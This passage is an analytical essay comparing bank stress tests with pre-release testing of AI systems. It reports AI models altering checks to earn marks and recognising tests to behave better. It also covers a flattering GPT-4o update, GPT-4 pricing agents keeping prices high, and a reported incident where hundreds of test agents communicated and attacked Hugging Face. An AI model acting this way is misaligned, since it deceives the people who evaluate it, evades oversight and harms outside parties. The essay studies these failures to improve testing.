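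If a bank's loans and the scenario change little from one year to the next, its projected losses should change little too. The Federal Reserve had also refined its models and had less reason to change them. But Glasserman and Tangirala point out that banks had incentives to avoid investments that the test penalised, and to align their own risk estimates with the Federal Reserve's. We can't tell from the correlation between successive years' projected losses how much each factor contributed.

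Another of their findings suggests that the test itself caused some of the sameness. In 2014, the Federal Reserve published results for two bad scenarios, each of which set the path of 28 economic variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers in all. Each bank's loss rates in the harsher scenario were almost a fixed multiple of those in the milder one, plus a constant. With so many numbers in each scenario, one would expect some loans to do relatively better in one and some in the other. Banks couldn't easily have arranged this pattern, and the researchers call it an artifact of the testing process.

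Investors seem to have learned little from the loss projections. On the day after the 2014 results, the stocks of banks with higher projected loss rates did no worse than those of other banks, after adjusting for overall market movements. The Federal Reserve had announced other decisions at the same time, including its rejection of Citigroup's capital plan, so this evidence is weak.

Glasserman and Tangirala accept that a predictable test still has value, because it requires banks to invest in assessing their risks. But they worry that banks will tailor their business to one familiar test and create new risks that are harder to detect.

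### How much banks have gamed stress tests

In his September 2025 speech, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's top bank supervisor from 2022 to early 2025, described how some banks in the late 2010s bought "macro hedges", contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars.

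The example bank could use the same trick. If supervisors project a loss of 2.5, the bank falls 0.5 short of the pass mark, but it can pass by buying a contract that pays 0.5 in a recession. The contract is short-term, so the bank has to keep buying new ones. Sellers charge far more once a recession looks likely, so the bank may lose its protection just as it starts to need it. Barr says supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

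The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, calls concerns about gaming "misplaced or significantly overstated". It was replying to a paper in which Daniel Tarullo considered whether to stop using the test to set capital requirements. The institute argues that supervisors could publish their models and scenarios and still keep the test up to date. Its members would benefit from publication, but there is little public evidence that banks have gamed the Federal Reserve's test. Barr gives one detailed example, which supervisors caught, and the high correlations can be explained without gaming.

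However, the Federal Reserve kept the details of its models secret during this period. A bank can't easily move into assets whose risk a model underestimates if it doesn't know which assets those are. The record is therefore some evidence that banks did little to game the secret test, but much weaker evidence about what they would do if the details were published.

### The dispute over publishing the test

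Since 2020, the Federal Reserve has used its stress test to set how much capital each large American bank must hold above the minimum. Banks complained that they couldn't check or contest the calculation behind a requirement worth billions of dollars. In December 2024, the Fed announced that it would open its models to public comment, and the banks' trade associations sued it over the test the same month.

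The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) detailed the central bank's plan to publish the equations, variables and coefficients of its 21 component models. The Fed would also invite comments on the scenarios every year, and on any important change to the models before using it.

The Federal Reserve would also publish guides to how it chooses the numbers in a scenario. One guide covers the gap between mortgage rates and the yield on ten-year government bonds. In the scenario, this gap would rise by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points and reach at least 3 points. If the gap starts at 2.5 points, a bank will know that the peak should be between 3.2 and 4.1 points. The Federal Reserve considered a simpler guide with a fixed rise of 1 point, but preferred a range because that would let it respond to risks that the current gap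 didn't reflect.

The Federal Reserve gave several reasons for disclosure. Outsiders, including academics, could find errors in the models. Banks could work out how a new line of business would affect their capital requirement and plan for it. Investors could judge each bank's risks better, and everyone could see that the same rules applied to all banks. Fairness matters because the test had become part of the law on bank capital, and people can usually read and challenge a legal rule before it binds them.

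In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) gave ten reasons for voting against the plan. His main objection is that disclosure amounts to giving banks the exam questions in advance. Banks could move into assets whose risks the models underestimate, or make their balance sheets look better for the test date. They could also influence the models through the comment process. Banks have reason to object only when a model overstates their losses, so their comments would tend to push requirements down.

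Barr also fears a loss of variety in how banks manage risk. If they all used the Federal Reserve's models, they would share the same blind spots, and many might buy the same assets, ones whose risks the models underestimate. A gap in a test of individual banks could then lead the banks to endanger one another. The ten banks in the earlier example were vulnerable because they all held the same asset, and a published test could give real banks a reason to do so.

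The two sides also disagreed about the effect on capital. The Federal Reserve said it didn't expect overall requirements to change materially. Barr calculated that its new models for credit, market and operational losses would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about 1 percentage point, or $115 billion. The Federal Reserve replied that changes to its revenue model would largely offset this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model relies on figures supplied by the banks, which would have reason to make them more optimistic. He added that the proposal acknowledged that gaming would increase but didn't estimate by how much.

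Barr would instead stop using the test to set capital requirements and raise the fixed requirements to make up the difference. Supervisors could then keep the models private and change the scenarios freely, because no bank's requirement would depend on them. He concedes that requirements would fit individual banks less well. A bank whose capital ratio would fall by 5 points in a recession might have to hold no more capital than one whose ratio would fall by 3. He would let the Federal Reserve set an individual requirement in exceptional cases.

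In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) set that year's stress test scenarios and froze capital buffers until 2027, when it could use models that reflected public comments. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) dissented because the freeze left buffers at outdated levels. But the freeze also gave banks less to gain from gaming the test.

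The June results don't settle the argument. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' combined capital fell less than in any test since 2020. Healthier banks or a milder scenario could explain the smaller fall, and Barr had called the proposed scenario mild by past standards before any bank took the test.

In September, Michelle Bowman, who now heads supervision, said the reforms would end an "opaque and unnecessarily unpredictable framework" (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress test coming soon*). The Federal Reserve's board adopted them on 30 September by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Barr opposed them again. On 3 December, the trade groups told the court they were dropping their suit (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit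 After Overhaul*).

TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* explains that the final rules keep most of the 2025 proposals. From 2028, the Federal Reserve will average each bank's two latest results, which it expects to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements. If a bank's projected fall in capital rises from 3 to 5 percentage points and stays there, its buffer will rise by 1 point in the first year and another in the second. Averaging makes planning easier, but it gives a bank that has become riskier an extra year before it must hold all the capital it needs.

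One of the changes makes the test harder to game. Each year, the Federal Reserve will test banks with large trading businesses against two market shocks and count the larger loss, so hedging against only one shock will no longer be enough.

Researchers will be able to check Barr's prediction by seeing whether banks move towards assets for which the published models project lower losses than the banks' own models do. If banks do this, the Federal Reserve can correct the published models, but banks will still know what they learned from the old ones.

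### AI systems that cheat on tests

AI developers also have reasons to train models to score well on tests. They advertise their scores on public tests, and a release may depend on a safety result. Training a model on programming problems can improve its programming ability as well as its test scores, so a higher score may entirely reflect greater ability, but it is misleading if it rises more than the improvement in ability justifies.

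This can happen without anyone at the company wanting it. In reinforcement learning, a program often marks the model's work, for example by running a set of checks on software the model was asked to repair. The model can earn full marks by repairing the fault or by altering the checks. If training rewards both, the model may learn to do both, and a good result in a later test could come from either.

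METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, ran into this problem in June 2026. It reports a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. One model's time horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated.

The two figures differ by a factor of at least 24. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, whether this model needed them would depend entirely on the scoring rule. The lower figure may not be the true one either, because counting every cheat as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and sometimes it may have cheated because that was easier.

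### Test questions that leak

A model can also score well because it has seen the questions. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where people post and discuss test questions, so this often happens by accident. Suppose a test has 500 questions and a model could solve 60 percent of them without having seen them. If it has memorised the answers to 100, it will get those right and solve 240 of the other 400. Its score will be 68 percent, and a tester who doesn't know this will overestimate its ability by 8 points.

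Testers can detect this by writing new questions of the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues did so in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Some models did noticeably worse on the new questions than on a well-known public set, but the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both. So a leak doesn't prove that a high score is undeserved.

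Publishing a stress test scenario in advance is the closest equivalent in banking to letting a model memorise test answers. But a bank that sees the scenario early has to change its holdings to benefit. If it sells the loans that would do worst, it becomes safer in that scenario, though perhaps not in others. A model that has memorised an answer may be no better at solving even a slightly different problem.

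### AI systems that recognise a test

A bank always knows when its supervisor is testing it and can make its accounts look better for the test, but the test doesn't make its borrowers more likely to repay. In a test of an AI system's behaviour, the evidence is what the system does during the test. If the system recognises the test and behaves better, the result is wrong even if the developer was honest and the questions were new, a problem that bank stress tests don't have.

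A closer parallel is the Volkswagen scandal of 2015. Volkswagen's engineers had written software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and reduced its pollution until the test ended. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because tests often look artificial. For example, a test may describe a company that doesn't exist or include a password left in plain view.

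Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, studied this with OpenAI in September 2025. In an experimental training run, evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. The researchers looked for it in the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, so they could miss a model that recognises a test without writing that down. The result also doesn't show that every model becomes more aware with training.

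A made-up example shows how such a rise could mislead a developer. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of cases, but never when it recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises 2 percent of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 4.9 percent. If it recognises 20.6 percent, the measured rate drops to about 4.0 percent. The developer would see misbehaviour fall by almost a fifth, although the model would behave exactly as before in real use. If the model recognised 90 percent of tests, the measured rate would be 0.5 percent.

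Apollo Research and OpenAI also found evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. After they trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, these actions became much rarer in tests. Covert actions became more common when they removed signs that the models knew they were being tested from the models' written reasoning, and less common when they added such signs. So some of the apparent improvement probably came from models noticing the tests.

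A model can behave differently in a test without intending to deceive anyone. A person who realises that a fire alarm is a drill, for example, may walk calmly to the exit without meaning to mislead the fire marshal. But the marshal still learns less than she hoped about how that person would behave in a real fire.

### Remedies and what they cost

A test that changes often is harder to prepare for. Glasserman and Tangirala suggest using more scenarios, and of different kinds. They would also like stress tests to include how institutions affect one another, because the results would then depend on the state of the whole system and be harder to predict. AI testers can likewise write new questions and keep them private. But new tests are expensive, and results from different tests are hard to compare. If the questions are private, outsiders also can't check whether a test is fair, which was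 the banks' complaint. The questions may not stay private either, since testers often have to send them to the developer's computers.

Supervisors can also make the date of a test harder to guess. Under its old rules, the Federal Reserve could apply its market shock to a bank's trading positions on any day between the start of October and the start of March. Its 2025 proposal widened that window. A bank would gain little by making its positions safer only at the end of the year. An unpredictable date helps more with trading positions, which change daily, than with loans, which a bank can't quickly rearrange anyway.

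Barr's proposal instead lowers the stakes of the test. This would be difficult in AI because people run many of these tests to decide whether to release a model. Developers have less reason to cheat on a test with no consequences, but if Carpenter and Ezell are right, they also have less reason to test thoroughly.

Testers can catch some cheating by reading records of what the model did, and can report results with and without the suspect attempts. They will sometimes disagree about what counts as cheating, because a model that finds a shortcut its instructions didn't forbid may have shown the resourcefulness the tester wanted to measure.

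A model is less likely to recognise a test that looks like real use, which is why OpenAI's replays of real conversations help. But for the most dangerous behaviour, testers have to invent the situation, and a capable model may recognise that it is a test, as Cohen and colleagues warned.

Developers could also penalise a model in training whenever it writes that it is being tested. But this might only teach it to stop writing this, and testers would lose their best sign that it recognises a test. Researchers can instead try to suppress the recognition itself by altering the model's internal activity, the method Angell and colleagues used to make models unsafe. They would then have to show that they had changed only the model's recognition of the test, and not how it would behave in real use.

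## Do AI harms come from the system or from its use?

An AI model that behaves the same way in tests and in use can still do harm that testers didn't foresee, because the harm may depend on how people or other systems respond to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the evaluation gap a central challenge and concludes that tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be.

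They give several reasons. Some tests don't measure the ability they are meant to measure, for example because a model can find the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. Testers also can't think of every use. Researchers got past some models' safeguards just by putting harmful requests in the past tense. Test scores also don't reflect what users do. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, experienced programmers believed that AI tools were speeding them up, but the tools made them 19 percent slower on complex tasks. Weidinger and colleagues cite a survey that found that, by December 2023, fewer than 6 percent of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with it.

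Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment from the Oxford Internet Institute as evidence that some harms appear only in use. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote thousands of replies from real conversations in a warmer tone, without changing the content, and retrained five language models on them. They then asked the original and the warm models questions about general facts, medicine and conspiracy theories. The warm models were wrong 7.4 percentage points more often on average, and 11.9 points more often when the user also expressed sadness. Yet nearly all of them did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. When the researchers instead trained two of the models to sound cold, errors rose little or fell, so the warmth probably caused the extra errors, not the retraining itself.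 Bengio and colleagues put the increase in errors at 10 to 30 points, a range that comes from the study's abstract and is well above the average in its results.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the one Bengio and colleagues draw. The usual tests missed the fault, but Ibrahim and colleagues found it with a better component test that involved no members of the public. They asked a model existing test questions, adding a sentence about the user's feelings to some of them, and any developer could do the same before release.

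Bengio and colleagues also cite a medical study in which models with strong test scores gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 interactions. They don't say how many such answers there were, which makes the finding hard to interpret.

### Good medical answers that users don't get

Stronger evidence comes from another Oxford study, which compared language models working alone with people using them. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine being ill, using ten scenarios that doctors had written, such as a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose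 members could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. People using the same models named one less than 35 percent of the time, compared with about 47 percent for the control group. The models alone chose the right level of urgency in 56 percent of cases, while people using them did so in at most 44 percent, no better than the control group.

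In the recorded conversations, many users left out important symptoms, and the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 70 percent of conversations. Many users then failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. Out of 100 cases, roughly 25 went wrong because the model never gave the user the right answer, and about 35 more because the user didn't use it. A test of the model alone can't detect either failure, because the tester supplies a complete description and reads the answer carefully.

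The participants were imagining their illnesses, and people in real pain might describe their symptoms better or take more care over the answer. The models also date from 2024. But the comparison with the control group is fair, because that group imagined the same illnesses.

A developer may be able to recover some of the loss by changing the system. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google with 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms to one of five randomly assigned versions of an AI agent. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user, with questions from a standard medical list or questions the agent chose itself. The agents that interviewed were about 28 percent more accurate on average than the one that let the user lead, and the source of the questions made no clear difference.

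Breda and colleagues counted an agent as accurate if its five suggestions included the diagnosis the user reported receiving from a health professional. This measure doesn't show whether users understood the suggestions or made a better decision, and in the Oxford trial more than half of the loss occurred at that stage. Breda and colleagues attribute the Oxford result largely to users giving poor information, but that seems to be only part of the explanation.

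### Simulated users are too easy to help

Recruiting a thousand people to test every new model is slow and expensive, so developers often have another language model play the user. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition about 61 percent of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results only weakly predicted the real ones.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed little of real people's frustration or vagueness, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also rated the agents more favourably. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), which draws on about 1,000 real conversations in 16 fields, also warns that tests with simulated users can make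 a chatbot look better than it is. In a safety test, that error is more dangerous than making the chatbot look worse.

Simulated users are still useful for finding faults, as long as nobody treats the success rate as a forecast. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests of medical chatbots for Kenya, South Africa and India, with simulated patients modelled on real conversations. The tests revealed unsafe behaviour that developers could correct before release, but the researchers still expect some failures to reach real users. Scoring the chatbots also took judgement. In one Kenyan case of vaginal bleeding, the chatbot referred the patient to a clinician instead of sending her for emergency care. The evaluators recorded the answer as one level too low, whereas the clinical lead called it a miss.

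### An update that flattered its users

Users can also change the model itself if the developer trains it on their reactions. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model agreed with users far too readily and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

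As one change, OpenAI had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies as an extra reward in training. The company thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

A small change in the mix of reward signals can reverse what a model learns. Suppose the main reward scores a frank reply 1 point higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering reply 3 points higher. If the ratings make up 20 percent of the total reward, the frank reply wins by 0.2 points (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3). If they make up 30 percent, the flattering reply wins by 0.2 points.

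OpenAI's automated tests before the release had looked good, and the small share of users who were given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery. OpenAI released the new version because of the good results and later called this the wrong decision.

This case suggests that testing with real users is not enough. OpenAI did test with real users, but it measured whether they liked the model, which it had just trained to be liked. A short trial also can't show whether a person is better off months after taking flattering advice. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) describes a similar problem in education, where AI systems that help students complete tasks often don't improve what the students remember later.

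It is also hard to say whether the harm came from the model or from its use. Users' reactions produced the fault, but by release it was in the model, where a component test could have found it. Ibrahim and colleagues ran such a test on their warm models. When the user stated a false belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. A component test can therefore catch what earlier users have taught a model, but not what the model will learn if the developer keeps training it on users' reactions.

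OpenAI said it would now treat behaviour problems such as unreliability or deception as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics look good. It also promised to add tests for flattery, to take testers' impressions more seriously and to let volunteers try some models before release. Most of these changes improve the testing of the model itself.

### Petrol prices that rose only when both rivals had software

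A fault that users have trained into a model stays in the model, where testers can find it, but pricing software can raise prices without any such fault. The shop that tested its pricing agent against last year's prices has a real counterpart in Germany, where automatic petrol-pricing software became widely available in 2017.

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues studied how pricing software affected petrol stations' margins, the difference between the price of fuel and what it costs the station. They had no list of the stations that used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in pricing that suggested a station had adopted it, such as responding much faster to a competitor. Stations that adopt the software may already differ from others, so the researchers relied on how widely each station's brand had adopted it elsewhere, which depends more on headquarters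 than on local conditions.

In the 2020 version of the study, stations without a nearby competitor gained nothing from the software. Where two stations competed, margins rose by 28 percent if both adopted it but didn't change if only one did. The increase began only about a year after adoption, which may mean the software needed time to learn that undercutting was unprofitable.

Pricing software might raise prices only if both competitors use it. Suppose two stations each sell 10,000 litres a day at a margin of 12 cents, earning €1,200 each. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and the other takes a day to notice, the cheaper station might sell 16,000 litres at a margin of 10 cents and earn €1,600. If the other has software that matches the cut within minutes, each station still sells 10,000 litres but earns only €1,000. A station facing a fast competitor therefore has little reason to cut its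 price. But if only one station has the software, it can still gain by undercutting the slower one, so prices stay low.

A regulator could have tested the software at one station, with a competitor across the road that didn't use it, and correctly found no effect on margins. She still wouldn't have learned what happens when the competitor buys the software too. She could also have read the program line by line without finding an instruction to keep prices high. The estimate depends on whether Assad and colleagues identified the right stations, but mistakes there would more likely hide a difference than create one that appears only when both stations adopt the software.

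Language models can reach the same result without a year of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in a simulated market, telling each to pursue its own firm's long-run profit. The agents couldn't message each other, and nobody had told them to cooperate, but their prices settled above the competitive level. Some of their written plans mentioned avoiding a price war. When the researchers also told the agents that a lower price usually brings more sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

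Nobody reading either set of instructions would have suspected a cartel. But the experiment's market was very simple, while real firms face new competitors and changing costs. The experiment therefore shows that language models can keep prices high in this way, but not that they do so in actual shops. It also shows that a tester can find the problem before release by running several agents together, the kind of simulation that supporters of system-wide tests recommend.

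AI systems can also fail together without reacting to one another. Bengio and colleagues warn that a small number of models now underlie services in health care, finance and education, so a fault in one model can spread to everything built on it. Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 1 in 10 good applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 good applicant in 1,000 will be turned away by all three. If they use the same model and it makes the same mistakes for each of them, 1 in 10 will. A component test would correctly find a 10 percent error rate in both cases. To learn how many good applicants can't borrow from any lender, a regulator also has to know which lenders share a model.

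### Twelve hundred agents in a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when many of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

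Whether tests of single agents could have revealed this depends on how so many agents came to take part. If each had acted independently, 700 out of 1,200 would mean that a lone agent in the same situation attacks about 58 percent of the time. OpenAI would then have had only about a 1 percent chance of seeing no attack in five runs.

Alternatively, an attack may start with very few agents, and the rest join after reading their messages. Suppose 1 agent in 1,000 would start an attack unprompted. A tester who ran 100 agents separately would have a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Among 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one starts an attack is about 70 percent, and one is enough if the others follow. Tests of single agents could therefore look reassuring even if hundreds of agents would later attack together.

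The volume of messages makes it more plausible that the attacks spread from agent to agent, but the count of 700 can't prove it. To find out, a tester would have to run the same agents with and without a way to communicate, in a properly sealed environment, and compare how many attack.

Even a test of several agents wouldn't have helped unless OpenAI had thought to let them communicate, which it believed they couldn't do. The barriers between the agents, and between the agents and the internet, also failed. This was an ordinary fault that engineers can test for without knowing anything about how agents influence one another. The incident therefore supports the view that danger comes from interaction, but also the case for better testing of individual components.

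### Dangers that belong to the model

Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that AI harms often arise from the interaction of models, companies' incentives and users' behaviour, none of which need be a problem alone. A model that regulators class as low-risk can become dangerous as part of a larger process. Paz concludes that better risk assessments won't solve the problem as long as they treat risk as an attribute of the system. He offers no data to support this. The petrol stations fit his description well, but the attack on Hugging Face fits less well, because a test of a single model had already shown much of the danger.

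That test came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates advanced models. In April 2026 it published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI had built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. The model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI cautioned that its network had no active defenders, so the result didn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

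The test involved no members of the public and no other agents, but its main finding proved correct. Three months before the attack on Hugging Face, it showed that the best models could carry out long intrusions largely by themselves. AISI had tested a different company's model, so the result was a general warning about what such models could do, not a forecast about OpenAI's agents. The test also couldn't show whether agents would attack a target nobody had given them. But the result gave anyone planning to run a thousand capable agents at once good reason to check the barriers around them.

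The test was informative because the harm depends on little besides the model's ability. Breaking into a network doesn't require a patient to describe symptoms correctly or a competitor to buy the same software. Defenders can still hinder the model, so their absence from the test matters.

### When people make a danger smaller

Other harms occur only if a person carries out what the model suggests. Developers worry that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons, and models do very well on written tests of the relevant knowledge. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues gave virologists and language models difficult questions about laboratory problems. The virologists correctly answered 22 percent of the questions in their own areas of expertise, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 percent.

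In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. They had 153 people with little laboratory experience attempt a series of standard virology procedures over eight weeks. A randomly chosen half could use language models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. Of those with language models, 5.2 percent completed the core procedures, compared with 6.6 percent of the others. That is only about four or five people in each group, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

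On this evidence, the written test greatly overstated the danger from beginners in 2025. Laboratory work requires more than knowing the right answer. It also takes manual skill and the ability to recognise what has gone wrong. Beginners may also have trouble asking the model the right question, as the people in the Oxford medical trial did.

The result doesn't rule out a real effect. So few people succeeded that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The group with AI help did somewhat better on four of the five individual procedures. When the researchers combined the results, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical procedure about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely. The trial also didn't measure the effect on trained biologists, who might be able to use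 advice that a beginner can't.

People's clumsiness with models may not protect against misuse for long either. Google's symptom agents became more accurate when they asked the questions instead of waiting for users to volunteer information. A model that asks a beginner about a failed experiment, or follows the work through a camera, might close part of the gap in the laboratory too. Developers want their models to be easier to use, and those improvements will also help dishonest users unless safeguards stop them. A reassuring trial therefore goes out of date when the model or the way people use it changes, and the models in this trial are more than a year old.

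### What a test of one system can inform about

A component test is most informative about harms a model can cause without much help or reaction from others. These include breaking into poorly defended networks and giving false or flattering answers to a particular kind of question. The test still has to include the right questions, and OpenAI's tests in April 2025 did not.

If a person has to act on the model's output, testing the model alone measures only the output. In the medical trial, the model's good answers helped users little, and in the laboratory trial, its expert knowledge gave beginners no clear advantage. In both cases the model did much better alone than people did with its help, but a tester can't apply a standard correction to the model's score, because the loss depends on the task and the users. She needs to run a trial with people like those who will use the system and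 measure what happens to them, which OpenAI's user trial didn't do. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that no good benchmarks exist yet for how people work with AI, so each such trial has to start more or less from scratch.

Component tests are least informative when the harm depends on what other AI systems do. The German software looked harmless at any single station, and an agent that almost never attacks by itself may attack once others have begun. In these cases component tests understate the danger, unlike the laboratory trial, which overstated it.

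This also weakens one of the best arguments for testing in advance, that a model which can't do something dangerous in a thorough test is safe however many people use it. The argument holds if each copy of the model works alone. If the copies can exchange messages, one may find the flaw that another needs, and a group may complete an attack that no single copy could. Testers who rely on this argument have to show that the copies can't communicate, or else test them as a group.

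## How far does the comparison with banks hold?

Bank supervisors have spent years on the problem of institutions that look sound individually but fail together. AI testers can borrow their methods only where the two fields are alike. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) compare the fields in detail in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a paper they call preliminary. They work for the Federal Reserve System but write in their own names. They think that banks' ways of governing risky models carry over to AI agents almost intact, that the formulas do so in part, and that capital doesn't at all.

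| Feature | Banks | AI systems | Effect on testing in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weaknesses | Many banks hold the same assets | Many users rely on a few models | Easier to find a shared fault, harder to foresee reactions |
| Speed | Runs and forced sales take hours to weeks | Agents can react within seconds | Harder |
| Serious failures | Rare, and each is different | Few on record | Harder |
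| Repeating a test | Nobody can rerun a bank | Testers can run thousands of copies | Much easier |
| Source of shocks | Mainly the economy | Often attackers who adapt | Harder |
| Loss and strength | Money and capital | No common unit | Harder |
| Rescue | Central banks can lend | No equivalent | A mistaken pass costs more |
| Lifespan | Holdings mostly change gradually | Developers replace models within months | Results expire sooner, but testers can check their methods more often |

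### Shared models, fast reactions and rare failures

Suppose 100 banks each use an AI agent that has a 1 percent chance of a serious fault in any year. If the agents run on different models and fail independently, an average of one bank a year will have trouble, and the chance that ten or more do in the same year is less than one in a million. If all the agents run on one model and the fault is in that model, the average is still one bank a year, but all 100 banks will have trouble at once in about one year out of 100, and none will in the other 99.

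Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) warn that ordinary stress tests capture this danger poorly, because the tests follow losses through what banks owe one another, which doesn't reveal who shares a model. Their report, *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (the same title as Meng and Chen's paper), was written for the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for risks to the whole financial system. They cite an estimate that ChatGPT has over 60 percent of generative AI subscriptions. But they add that the problem is older than AI, since four suppliers already had more than half the market for financial risk management systems.

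A fault in a shared model can still be easy to find. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that disabled millions of Windows computers. A trial on a few computers would very probably have revealed the fault. The damage was far larger because so many computers shared the software, but the sharing didn't make the fault harder to detect. Testers can also study one shared model more thoroughly than they could study 100 different ones.

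Agents' reactions to one another are harder to test, and using different models doesn't remove them. Nagaraj and Lee note that agents may copy one another more under stress, and so act alike even without sharing a model. Suppose that for every extra unit the average agent sells, each agent sells another 0.2 units. Initial sales of 10 units then grow to 12.5. If panic raises the response from 0.2 to 0.8, the same initial sales grow to 50. A tester who measured the response on a calm day would have expected only 12.5.

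Speed leaves people less time to correct a mistaken forecast. Cecchetti and colleagues note that "flash crashes", sudden price falls that fast automated trading can set off, have done limited damage so far because prices soon recovered. They fear that AI will bring similar speed to the rest of the financial system. A tester can simulate fast agents as easily as slow ones, but the outcome may depend on tiny differences in who acts first. Cecchetti and colleagues therefore recommend stronger circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far, whatever the cause.

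Data on serious failures are scarce in both fields. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, report that a typical developed country has a systemic banking crisis in one year out of 43. If crises came at random at that rate, 20 years of data from one country would contain no crisis about 62 percent of the time. Pooling data from several countries helps less than it might, because supervisors have to write rules about details, and these differ from crisis to crisis even when the basic causes, such as heavy borrowing and a rush for the safest assets, are the same. Danielsson and Uthemann give the example of 2008, when hardly anyone knew beforehand that the important detail was how banks had packaged risky mortgages and which parts they had kept.

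### What testers can do with a copy

AI testers' biggest advantage over bank supervisors is that they can repeat a test thousands of times, changing one thing at a time. A tester can start the same agents from the same position, let them exchange messages in half of the runs, and attribute any consistent difference to the messages. A supervisor can't put a real bank through a crisis, restore it to its earlier state and try again with one thing changed, so economists have to compare a few past crises that differed in dozens of ways.

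However, she can copy only the AI system. She has to invent the customers, competitors and markets around it, and more runs will make her more certain about what happens in that setting without making it more realistic. For example, simulated patients were easier to help than real ones, and running ten times as many would have made the result more precise but no more accurate.

Attackers also make an AI system's surroundings less predictable. In the standard model of bank losses, the common cause is the state of the economy, whereas an attacker studies a system's defences and may hide instructions in a document that an agent will read. Nagaraj and Lee therefore argue that a record of past attacks puts no upper limit on future ones. They compare simulated attacks on AI agents to "effective challenge", in which independent experts look for flaws in a bank's models. They say these experts need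 the skill to find flaws, a reason to look for them and enough influence to get changes made. AI testers who depend on the developer for access or payment may lack both the incentive and the influence.

### Adding up losses in different units

A bank estimates its expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share it would lose and the amount owed. If a borrower who owes £100,000 has a 2 percent chance of default, and the bank would lose 40 percent, the expected loss is £800. Nagaraj and Lee propose a similar formula for an AI agent:

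expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

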